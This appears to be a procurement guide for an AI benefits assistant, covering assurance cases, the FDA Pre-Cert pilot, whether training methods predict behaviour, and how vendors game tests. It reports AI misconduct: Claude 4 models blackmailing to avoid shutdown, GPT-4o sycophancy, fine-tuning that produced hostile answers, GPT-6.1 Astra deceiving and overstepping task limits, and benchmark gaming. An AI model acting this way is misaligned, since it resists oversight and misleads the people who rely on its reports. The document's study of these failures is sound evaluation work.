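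Modelling attacks and scanning code are also parts of a process, and they apparently worked, so this example does not show that process is useless. The certificate measured something else. The National Research Council compares the Common Criteria to judging a building's security by its door locks. Evaluators concentrated on security features, but attackers looked for errors anywhere in the product, and vendors could often leave troublesome features out of the version they submitted. A buyer of AI could make the same mistake by checking that a vendor holds risk reviews without asking whether the reviews ever find anything.

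The aviation evidence is more mixed. One study found no discernible difference in remaining defects between level A and level B software under DO-178B, the previous version of the standard. Some of the defects were serious. The lack of difference suggests that the extra coverage testing at level A achieved little. However, the comparison is a poor test of the standard as a whole because the two levels share nearly all their objectives.

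Defenders of DO-178B could point out that airliners had flown with software for decades and that investigators had implicated the software in only a handful of accidents. The committee takes this record seriously and suggests that the standard may work indirectly. Strict rules can attract careful engineers, drive out less skilled ones and make managers more willing to spend money on safety. An engineer at a large computer company told the committee that compulsory spending on safety had made managers there more open to better practices in general.

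Aviation software has a good safety record, but it is hard to credit that record to the certification standard alone. Aviation also has vigorous accident investigators, clear liability, powerful customers and companies with long experience of building critical systems. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 made the record look less reassuring, because the flight-control software involved largely did what its designers had specified. Security products had certification without most of aviation's other safeguards, and their record was poor. An AI vendor selling to a benefits office is probably closer to the security case, since no accident investigator will examine why its assistant misstated a deadline.

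There is still very little direct evidence about which practices work. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini complained that companies had spent 20 years building critical software without documenting how well their methods performed. They argued that nobody could say how much confidence good practice justified, though they did not object to the practice itself.

### Assurance cases

The National Research Council recommends that developers state their claims about a system and show why the evidence supports them. The result is usually called an assurance case, although the committee prefers "dependability case". It starts with a specific claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. Developers may choose their own methods but have to explain why those methods are good enough.

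The following fragment for the benefits assistant uses invented evidence. The main claim is that no more than 3% of the answers the assistant gives in its first year will misstate a rule, an amount or a deadline.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The delivered version has an error rate below 3% on questions like those in the test | 20 wrong answers in 1,000, for an upper limit of about 2.9% | Luck: an assistant with a 2.9% error rate would do this well about once in 20 tests |
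| The test questions resemble what claimants will ask | The agency drew them at random from queries during a trial in one office | Claimants elsewhere may ask about other things |
| The caseworkers recognised the wrong answers | A second caseworker marked 200 answers independently and agreed on all of them | Both may have used the same outdated handbook |
| Claimants will use the version that the agency tested | The vendor's change log, and a contract term requiring a retest before any update | The model's developer may change it without telling the vendor |

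The last row relies on a management criterion. The committee expects every case to need some evidence of this kind, if only to show that the software in use is the software that was tested. This gives process evidence a smaller role than it has under DO-178C. The change log connects an accuracy test to the product that claimants will use, but it is not supposed to show that the assistant is accurate.

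Writing the case out also makes gaps easier to find. The fragment doesn't cover a mid-year change in the benefit rules, and a reviewer who noticed could ask for another row.

The main claim may itself rest on a false assumption. In 1993 an Airbus landing in Warsaw in heavy winds skimmed on water for nine seconds before its reverse thrust came on, and it overran the runway. The software was designed to block reverse thrust until both sets of landing gear were compressed. According to the committee, the software met its specification flawlessly, but the specification falsely assumed that a plane on the ground always compresses both. The main claim here likewise assumes that claimants will understand an accurate answer, so the case needs a separate claim that they will, supported by evidence from claimants.

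Assurance cases have weaknesses too. The vendor normally writes the case, knows the system best, and wants the buyer to accept it. A small agency may lack the staff to challenge a long technical argument, even though the committee suggests that reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth as much as preparing it. The committee also admits that it found little data on which approaches make software dependable. Nobody had shown that systems with good assurance cases fail less often, so the committee's criticism of process standards also applies to its own proposal. The proposal's advantage is that a reader can see which claims have support.

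### The FDA's attempt to certify companies

In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, began testing whether it could rely more heavily on evidence about how a company is managed. Companies update medical software often, and the FDA's device-by-device reviews were slow to keep up. The agency tested whether it could appraise a company once, "precertify" it if it had a strong culture of quality, and then review its products more briefly. It would also monitor how the products performed after release.

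Nine companies took part. The number stayed below ten because US law requires an agency to get special approval before collecting the same information from ten or more. As the FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains, the pilot had three main parts:

1. FDA staff appraised the companies in person and remotely, looking at subjects such as leadership, risk management, testing and control of changes.
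2. They collected 250 possible indicators of performance, including complaints, defects and how often a company had to withdraw an update.
3. They compared the new approach with ordinary reviews, first on applications that the FDA had already decided and then on new ones, without letting the experiment affect the decisions.

The FDA learned more from figures showing how well a company's processes worked than from its written procedures alone. But the early appraisals had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. Reviewers could work with either a simple statement that a company was precertified or a detailed appraisal report. Summaries with a level of detail in between raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves.

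The main finding for a buyer is that appraising a company could not replace reviewing its product. The FDA concluded that it would still need to check clinical performance and cybersecurity for at least some moderate-risk devices, and that these checks were particularly valuable for high-risk and novel ones. Even among low-risk devices, it could not yet identify those for which an appraisal alone would be enough. It did think appraisals could shorten reviews by covering matters common to all of a company's products.

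The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot ended in September 2022, mainly for legal reasons. The FDA could not require companies to supply the extra information. It had also limited the trial to an approval route for new types of device, which few of the participants' products used. Any special rules it set through that route would have applied to similar devices from companies outside the pilot. The FDA decided it needed new legislation to go further. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* quotes an expert who had warned early on that the agency lacked the authority and who felt vindicated.

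The FDA's pilot produced limited results for five years of work. Jones (2022), in *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, complained that the FDA's report seemed to contain no "key findings". More importantly, the pilot never tested whether companies with better appraisals make safer devices. The FDA assumed that rigorous processes result in safe and effective software, and nine volunteer companies with few devices could hardly have confirmed or refuted that.

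A purchasing agency would not face the same legal obstacle, because it can use the contract to require information, but it would face the same problem of evidence. Knowing that a vendor is well run might help the benefits agency decide which bidders to consider, but the agency would still have to test the assistant.

### What carries over to trained models

The upper limit on failure rates applies to a language model as it does to any other software, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the system works. It requires a definition of failure and a suitable sample of questions.

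Structural coverage does not carry over to language models. In conventional software, an engineer can read the line that checks a claimant's savings and compare it with the requirement. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody wrote any of them to carry out a particular benefit rule. The code that runs the model is ordinary software, but answering a few questions would run most of it without showing whether the answers are right. Formal proof is also difficult because engineers can only prove that a program meets a specification, and they cannot write out "gives accurate advice to claimants" line by line.

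Training records could fill part of this gap if training methods reliably predicted behaviour. Experience with older software is a reason to ask for evidence that they do before relying on the records. Littlewood and Strigini's calculation about track records also applies, so a developer's earlier good models are not enough to rule out rare failures in the next one.

When a vendor updates a system, the agency should repeat the whole test with fresh questions, instead of checking only the answers that the vendor set out to fix. The National Research Council treats a modified program as a new one, which means re-examining the evidence for it. Faulty software caused 242 of the medical device recalls in an FDA study covering 1992 to 1998, and in 192 of those cases developers had introduced the defect while maintaining the software. A change to a language model's training or system prompt can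 also affect answers on subjects that the developer never meant to touch.

Engineers have also learned to avoid depending on one complex component. The National Research Council advises them to make each critical property depend on a few small parts that they can examine thoroughly. For the benefits assistant, a conventional program could calculate the deadline from the claimant's details and display the date separately from the model's explanation. Engineers could then verify that program with standard methods. The model might still misinterpret the claimant and give the program the wrong details, so the display should show which details the program used.

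The agency can also reduce the harm from an error. Littlewood and Strigini mention a British nuclear guideline that barred planners from assuming safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the rest of the plant had to provide any additional protection. A benefits office could have a caseworker confirm any advice not to apply, or accept a late claim from someone the assistant misinformed. With these protections, the office would not need to prove that the assistant almost never makes a serious mistake.

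Use after launch provides evidence that no earlier test can. The agency could start with one office, mark a random sample of the system's answers to claimants' real questions, and expand only if the results are good. Marking 250 answers a month would produce a sample of 3,000 in a year, for about 100 hours of work. The agency would have to restart the count whenever the vendor changed the system.

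## Whether a training method predicts behaviour

Suppose a bidder for the benefits assistant truthfully states that the developer trained the underlying model by RLHF or from a constitution. The agency can infer very little from the method's name about what answers claimants will get, though it can infer a good deal more from some details of how the method was applied.

### What the labels leave open

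RLHF trains a model using raters' choices between answers, often alongside other rewards, such as one for code that runs. Someone has to decide which prompts the model answers, who the raters are, what they should prefer, how much each reward counts and when to stop training.

These decisions can change a model's behaviour while the name of the method stays the same. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, contrary to OpenAI's Model Spec. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted its feedback signals.

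In tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to a gap in the prompts used for safety training, which was mostly RLHF on ordinary chats. The model had no tools in those chats, whereas in the blackmail tests it could read and send email. The behaviour may therefore have occurred even though the raters judged the chats correctly.

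The description "trained from a constitution" leaves just as much open, because it would be true of models trained from documents of very different lengths. Anthropic introduced the method in a 2022 paper on "constitutional AI", in which a model's own judgements replaced many of the human ratings. *Living constitutions* (2026), which compares successive versions of Claude's constitution, reports that the constitution in that paper had under 350 words. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that the January 2026 version has more than 35,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

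The developer also has to turn the text into training data, and small differences in how it does this can greatly change the model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted the advice under instructions to follow the constitution, then rewrote it with the relevant passage in view. A Claude Sonnet 4 model trained on the results misbehaved in about 1% of tests that offered it a chance to blackmail, sabotage or frame someone. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate was 19%, only slightly below the 22% measured before the training. A vendor could truthfully say that the training data for either model came from the constitution.

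*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a similar experiment with constitutions that tell a model to avoid risk. The amount of training mattered more than most details of the constitution's text, and Google's Gemma models took on the intended character much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen models did.

Principles can also conflict. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that human raters and training algorithms then have substantial discretion over which answer counts as better. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts guiding a model by clear rules with cultivating good judgement. The more a developer relies on judgement, the less a buyer can predict from the text what the model will say in a particular case.

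### Do models follow their own developer's document?

If training from a document reliably made a model follow it, each developer's models should be especially good at following their own developer's rules. Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against OpenAI's Model Spec, an earlier Anthropic constitution for Claude, and rules that Google's DeepMind wrote in 2022 for a chatbot called Sparrow. They used 20 machine-written prompts for each of 118 rules, and language models judged the answers. When each developer's own model did the judging, Anthropic's model complied with Anthropic's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's with OpenAI's 76% and Google's with Google's 64%. The Google figure is hard to interpret because DeepMind wrote the rules for a different system.

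The more telling comparison is across developers. Anthropic's models complied with the Model Spec better overall than OpenAI's own models did.

Some of the failures came from the wording of the Model Spec, which limited models to generic advice and a disclaimer when someone is in immediate danger. The judges therefore marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, repeated the cross-developer comparison with a control. They broke the Model Spec and Claude's constitution into separate rules and wrote four prompts for each, from a plain request to one that pressed the model to break the rule. Two Claude models scored 13.4 and 12.1 points higher out of 100 on the constitution than on the Model Spec. The control models, three from Google and Meta with no connection to either document, also scored higher on the constitution, by 9.6 points on average,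 so it was apparently easier to follow regardless of training. After subtracting that difference, the Claude models had advantages of 3.8 and 2.5 points on their own developer's text and GPT-4o had a disadvantage of 2.7 points on its developer's text, but none of these results is statistically distinguishable from zero.

GPT-4o broke the Model Spec's strictest rules in 36% of its answers, while the two Claude models broke them in about 19%. The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because the version of GPT-4o that Rhodes and Singer tested was 16 months older than that edition of the Model Spec. But GPT-5.5, which came out after that edition, still did worse than the Claude models in a smaller comparison, at 32% against 22% and 23%. The exact rates depend on which model scores the answers. When two other models rescored a sample, one put GPT-4o's rate at 22.5% and the other at 42.5%,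 although the ranking of the tested models hardly changed.

One possible explanation is that the two documents ask for much the same things, such as honesty and care with dangerous requests, so training a model from either one teaches it most of the other. In that case, a buyer might learn something from knowing that a developer used any document of this kind. But even if the developer trained the model from the text in the contract, the buyer still couldn't assume that the model follows that text.

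Models trained from the same document also differ, particularly where its principles conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had language models write more than 400,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers gave the requests to 12 models from four developers, including five OpenAI models all covered by the Model Spec.

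Three of the 12 models then judged whether the OpenAI answers complied. One judge, OpenAI's o3, was also among the five models being tested. All five models passed on 76% of a random sample of the requests, but on only 18% of the requests where they had disagreed sharply. Where disagreement was greatest, all five failed in almost 10% of cases, and the researchers traced many of these failures to contradictions in the Model Spec. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time.

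The benefits assistant would face similar conflicts. A claimant might ask it for a letter saying that she is certain to win her appeal. Whether the model writes it would depend on whether it puts the user's instructions or honesty first. If the agency cares which comes first, it should include such requests in its test.

Developers' own measurements also show differences between models trained to follow the same document, and newer models are not always better. In Guo and Wolfe's evaluation, GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Model Spec 87% of the time, slightly less often than the older GPT-5 Thinking. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 adheres to the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 but is slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. It also reports that Sonnet 5 is less aligned than the company's more capable recent models.

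### What comes after the constitution

The best evidence that constitutions work comes from Anthropic's own experiments. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning.

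Outside researchers have found such training much more fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a shipping business in which a model picks a crew for each voyage. They trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter even when it costs them money. Then they gave it 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

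The researchers then repeated the experiment, but with 164 of the examples (2%) showing a dispatcher choosing profit over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so an official who asked about its values would have received the right answers.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small OpenAI model on a constitution and then rewarded it for breaking the rules. The model learned to break them, although some effects of the constitution survived. Before giving a harmful answer, it often reasoned that its rules did not cover the request.

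These results are compatible with Anthropic's. The reinforcement learning in Anthropic's experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, which was consistent with the constitution, while the later training in the other experiments conflicted with it. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if a later stage rewarded cheating. The experiment with the charter is artificial, and Baines and colleagues accept that it may not reflect how leading companies train their models. Even so, a buyer who knows about the constitution but not what the later training rewarded is missing information that may matter more.

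### Small additions with wide effects

Later training can also change behaviour unrelated to its subject. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 programming tasks with solutions that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. With GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%.

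Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code in examples where the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The researchers suspect the model picks up the apparent intention behind the examples, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested.

The effect is also less common than one would expect from the headline figures. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both very large. They also note that the original researchers measured a rate of 6%, not 20%, on a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance. In most of the cases Schreiber and Goldstein studied, stopping the training early avoided the problem and preserved at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues doubt that early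 stopping is a dependable remedy, because the skill and the misbehaviour were harder to separate in their experiments.

A buyer is more likely to face a milder version of this problem. The small firm that builds the benefits assistant might fine-tune a model on a few hundred old caseworker letters to match the office's style. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two older open models became easier to trick into harmful answers after training on ordinary maths, code or sentiment data. Newer models may be more resistant, but the agency cannot assume so. The original developer's statement about training would still be true of the model it released, but the agency would be buying the fine-tuned version.

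The source of the examples can also matter. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. Another model trained on them could become misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and nobody reading the data would have found anything wrong with it.

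### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and planned to release the new version in October. People expected the new version to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more likely than earlier models to deceive people and to overstep the limits of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

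OpenAI produced the two models within weeks of each other and presumably meant both to follow its Model Spec. A contract that accepted any model trained to follow the Model Spec would probably have accepted GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI discovered the difference between the two models by testing.

The case is better evidence for a management criterion. OpenAI had a release standard and applied it to a product it had planned to sell. This is more useful to a buyer than a written procedure, because the review found a problem and the company acted on it even though this disrupted its sales plans. But outsiders don't know what the pass mark was or how narrowly earlier models met it. They also can't count the faults the tests missed, since a model with such faults would have gone on sale.

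Jackson argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous model reaches the public. A purchasing agency can't settle that question, but it can set its own pass mark for what it buys. It could also ask the vendor for its release criteria and the delivered version's scores against them.

### How training information helps testers

Details about training are more useful for designing tests than for replacing them. A buyer who knew that Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chats without tools would have had a reason to test the model with an email account. The lack of tools mattered, because when Anthropic added tool descriptions to some of its training chats, behaviour in the blackmail tests and similar ones improved faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

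In a separate test, Baines and colleagues used worked examples that covered only five of the charter's seven clauses, so the other two appeared only in the earlier training documents. GLM-4.5-Air learned the five fully but followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never seen the documents. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing a model following them. A tester who knew which rules the examples covered would therefore concentrate on the rest. For the benefits assistant, this might mean asking more questions in Spanish if all the raters worked in English, or more questions about overpayments if no sample conversation dealt with them.

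Information about training can also change how much a buyer should rely on a good score. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like its blackmail tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. A buyer who knew about the training would give the blackmail score less weight and write different tests.

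When something goes wrong, the agency needs to know the cause to judge whether a repair will last. If the assistant starts agreeing with claimants who have misread the rules, a vendor that finds its training gave too much weight to users' approval can correct the weighting. Without knowing the cause, the vendor may only be able to add a line to the system prompt.

### Design or accident: the US ban

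The US ban on "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments is a hard test of how useful training information is, because two models can give identical answers when only one developer has broken the rule. A political slant can easily arise by accident. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites research that traces models' political leanings to pre-training text, and a finding that training for truthfulness made larger models lean further left. A developer could therefore make its model less neutral by pursuing the truth-seeking that the same executive order demands.

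Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on only 200 answers to economics questions, written in dry academic prose from a free-market viewpoint. The answers were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's screening of training data. The model then moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment and other subjects that the answers never mentioned. Training on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it to the left. A set of 50 answers about workplace policy, of a kind that a company might well use, also shifted the model's politics. The fine-tuned models' scores on a standard maths test changed by no more than a percentage point, so a check of their general ability would not have revealed the shift.

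Suppose the agency's assistant disparages people who claim benefits. If the raters' instructions favoured such answers, the developer intended them. If the base model already had the same slant before any rater saw it, an accident is more plausible. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model, and reports that their political stances leaned the same way before and after post-training and differed only in strength. A vendor with access to its base model could offer a similar comparison in its defence.

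Such a comparison would show when the slant appeared, but not whether anyone intended it. A developer can choose pre-training text for its politics, or strengthen a leaning by accident later on. The economics experiment is even harder to classify. A vendor that did the same thing would have intended the free-market view of economics but not the opinions on criminal justice, and an official would have to decide whether the ban covers an unplanned effect of a deliberate choice. The instructions for generating the answers might not help, since Graham and colleagues expressly forbade partisan vocabulary and any mention of parties or politicians.

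The vendor's own test results might be the most revealing record. A vendor that measured the shift before release and sold the model anyway would struggle to claim it was an accident. The agency can therefore use training information to settle the clear cases under the ban and narrow down the others. But it can protect claimants without proving intent, by testing the assistant for the slant and rejecting it if the slant is present.

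### Which training facts to ask for

In the contract, the agency should ask for facts that would change what it tests or what it does after a failure. The following would meet that standard for the benefits assistant.

| Ask the vendor for | Use to the agency |
|---|---|
| Every stage of training after the developer's general release, including the vendor's own fine-tuning, with the data | Shows whether the developer's published results still apply to the delivered model |
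| What the later stages rewarded | Reveals rewards that conflict with the constitution, such as one for keeping users satisfied |
| The situations, languages and tools that the behavioural training covered | Directs test questions to what it left out |
| Raters' instructions, or the version of the constitution, with any order of priority among principles | Identifies conflicts to test, and helps separate design from accident |
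| Any model that generated training data | Allows a check for known faults in that model |
| Tests that resemble the training data | Tells the agency which scores to discount |
| Known failures of the model and their causes | Gives testers a starting point and shows whether the vendor can diagnose faults |

These are disclosure requirements, and a vendor that builds on someone else's model may be able to disclose only its own work. In that case the agency should require at least the first row. It should also forbid further training or a change of model without a new test, since 164 examples were enough to reverse a model's behaviour in the charter experiment.

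A contract doesn't need to name the training method. The sample training clause for the benefits assistant required RLHF, with caseworkers among the raters and instructions to favour answers that admit doubt. The agency could drop the RLHF requirement, ask for the instructions, and add test questions whose correct answer is "I don't know". Developers that taught their models to admit doubt in another way could then bid.

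## How vendors can pass behavioural tests without the behaviour

An outcome criterion protects claimants only if the assistant works as well for them as it did in the test. A vendor can get a good score without meeting that condition by building the product around the test conditions, entering many versions and keeping the best result, training on the questions, or selling a different version from the one it entered. A language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, even if nobody at the vendor intended this. Vehicle makers were gaming tests long before AI developers were, and researchers have measured the effects much better for vehicles.

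### Engines built for the laboratory

In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency limited nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy truck engines. Its laboratory test measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. The engines passed, but according to Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, manufacturers had programmed them to change their settings after a long stretch on the open road, which improved fuel economy and increased pollution. The trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths.

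Seven diesel engine manufacturers settled with the EPA in 1998. The EPA's *Cummins Engine Company Diesel Engine Clean Air Act Settlement* puts the penalties at $83.4 million and the companies' total spending at more than $1 billion. The manufacturers denied having installed "defeat devices", which reduce pollution control outside the test. Critics of the EPA's lawsuit argued that the engines had passed the only test the agency had written. Their argument had some merit, because the test was fixed and published, so the manufacturers knew exactly when emissions would count.

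Volkswagen later did much the same with its diesel cars. Their software apparently detected laboratory equipment, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. US law expressly banned defeat devices, so this was closer to fraud than to gaming. It went on for nearly seven years and led to a $14.7 billion judgment against the company.

Regulators caught Volkswagen only because a small non-profit had paid a university researcher to test two of its cars on the road, as The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* explains. The benefits agency could similarly let researchers and welfare advisers test the live assistant and publish what they find. But two cars were enough only because the difference between lab and road emissions was so large. To show that an assistant's error rate is 3% rather than the permitted 2%, outsiders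 would need to mark well over 1,000 answers.

### A gap that grew with the stakes

Europe's fuel-economy test existed for years before much depended on its results. The law required carmakers to display them on labels, but no European policy was tied directly to them. In 2007 the EU announced binding limits based on the test, and several countries then linked car taxes to it.

Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law*, Reynaert and Sallee (2016) compared cars' official fuel-consumption ratings with a Dutch fuel-card company's records of about 24 million fuel purchases by 266,616 drivers. The drivers entered their odometer reading each time they filled up, so the researchers could calculate how much fuel each car really used.

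Cars released between 1998 and 2006 used 12% to 20% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, and for cars released in 2014 the gap was almost 55%. Official consumption had fallen from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres in 2006 to less than 4, but consumption on the road had fallen only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement was false.

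Carmakers could do this without secret software. They paid the independent facilities that ran the tests, and the rules did not expressly forbid submitting modified cars. Press accounts describe test cars with special tyres, no side mirrors and tape over the seams in the bodywork.

Reynaert and Sallee think the gap cannot be explained by drivers becoming more careless as their cars became more efficient, because diesels were about 30% more efficient than petrol cars and did not show a correspondingly larger gap. Most of the drivers had company cars and may not have been typical, but that would not explain why the gap grew. It grew at every large carmaker, so buyers could not have avoided the problem by choosing a trusted brand.

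Buyers also had little reason to complain. Honest compliance would have made cars more expensive, and Reynaert and Sallee calculate that buyers gained more from lower prices than they lost from misleading labels. The higher carbon emissions harmed the public instead. A benefits agency could similarly get a cheap assistant with a passing score while claimants suffer from its errors.

A vendor can tune a benefits assistant to do well on tidy test questions about one benefit at a time, even if it struggles with claimants' real questions. The agency can counter this by taking test questions from claimants' actual letters, emails and calls, leaving in the spelling mistakes and missing details. This works less well for a new service, because people may ask a chatbot things they would never have put in a letter.

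### The best of 27 attempts

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into a score for each model. Developers care a great deal about the resulting leaderboard.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few large companies had privately tested many unreleased versions of their models on a leaderboard without having to publish all the scores. In one month before it released its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 versions, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

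Suppose all 27 versions were equally good, and each score was the true level plus independent, normally distributed noise. The chance that one score is no more than *z* standard deviations above the true level is Φ(*z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the chance for all 27 is Φ(*z*)<sup>27</sup>. This equals one half when Φ(*z*) is about 0.975, so the median of the highest score is about 1.95 standard deviations above the true level. Its mean is slightly higher, at about two standard deviations.

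The same thing could happen with the benefits assistant. Suppose its true error rate is 3%, above the 2% that the sample outcome clause allows. In 1,000 questions it would make 30 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.4. The table shows what happens if the vendor can enter several equally good versions, each with a fresh set of questions, and report only the best result.

| Versions entered | Average number of errors by the best version | Chance that at least one passes |
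|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3% |
| 5 | 24 | 16% |
| 10 | 22 | 29% |
| 27 | 20 | 60% |

To test this on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference is within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer who can choose between scores benefits from that error.

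LMArena is more persuasive about the size of the effect. It estimates that selection adds about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, but these depended on how much variation they assumed between versions. They also give conflicting figures, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both sides have an interest, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on it.

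Some of the gain from selection can be real. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059. The first may have been better, in which case users gain if the developer releases it. New votes can show how much of the difference was luck. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allow developers to test several versions privately, but a pre-release score remains "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

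The agency could allow each bidder one entry and then retest the winner with new questions. It should retest even if every bidder is honest, because choosing the best of ten bids favours lucky ones in the same way. An assistant with a true error rate of 3% that passed the first test would still have only a 3% chance of passing the retest. But the agency would have to mark another 1,000 answers, and it would sometimes reject a good product. An assistant with a true error rate of 1.4% fails a single test about one time in 20 and would fail at least one of two tests almost one time in ten.

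### Questions the model has already seen

A model can do well on a question because its developer included that question in the training data. If the benefits assistant had memorised the answers to a third of the test, a true error rate of 3% would look like 2%, and the assistant would have roughly an even chance of passing.

Training a model even on questions that are only similar to those in a test can raise its score a great deal. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions of the same type. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena points out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show that a developer could gain as much on the live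 leaderboard. The experiment is still relevant to public buyers, because an acceptance test with fixed questions is more like ArenaHard than like the live leaderboard, which gets new questions every day.

Developers can also train on test questions by accident, because much of their training text comes from the internet, where public benchmarks and discussions of the answers tend to end up. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks, OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the material. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra clearly outperformed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on those too. Memorization therefore probably doesn't fully explain the perfect score, though OpenAI needed new questions to find that out.

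A held-back test deals with this problem the first time an agency uses it. After that, the questions may no longer be secret, because most commercial models run on the servers of the developer, which receives every question. Singh and colleagues describe the same thing on Chatbot Arena, where companies that host their own models can collect all the prompts sent to them. The agency can forbid the vendor to keep the questions or train on them, much as GSA's clause forbids training on government data, but it would struggle to check whether the vendor obeyed. If the model's weights are public, the agency can run the test on its own computers. Otherwise it should write new questions for each test.

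Comparing scores on old and new questions can reveal leakage, but only if there is a lot of it. If an assistant made 20 errors on 1,000 old questions and 30 on 1,000 new ones, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### The tested version and the version on sale

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Users who tried the model were puzzled, because it did not seem better than models ranked below it. The likely explanation, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". Voters were therefore judging a version that other users could not get.

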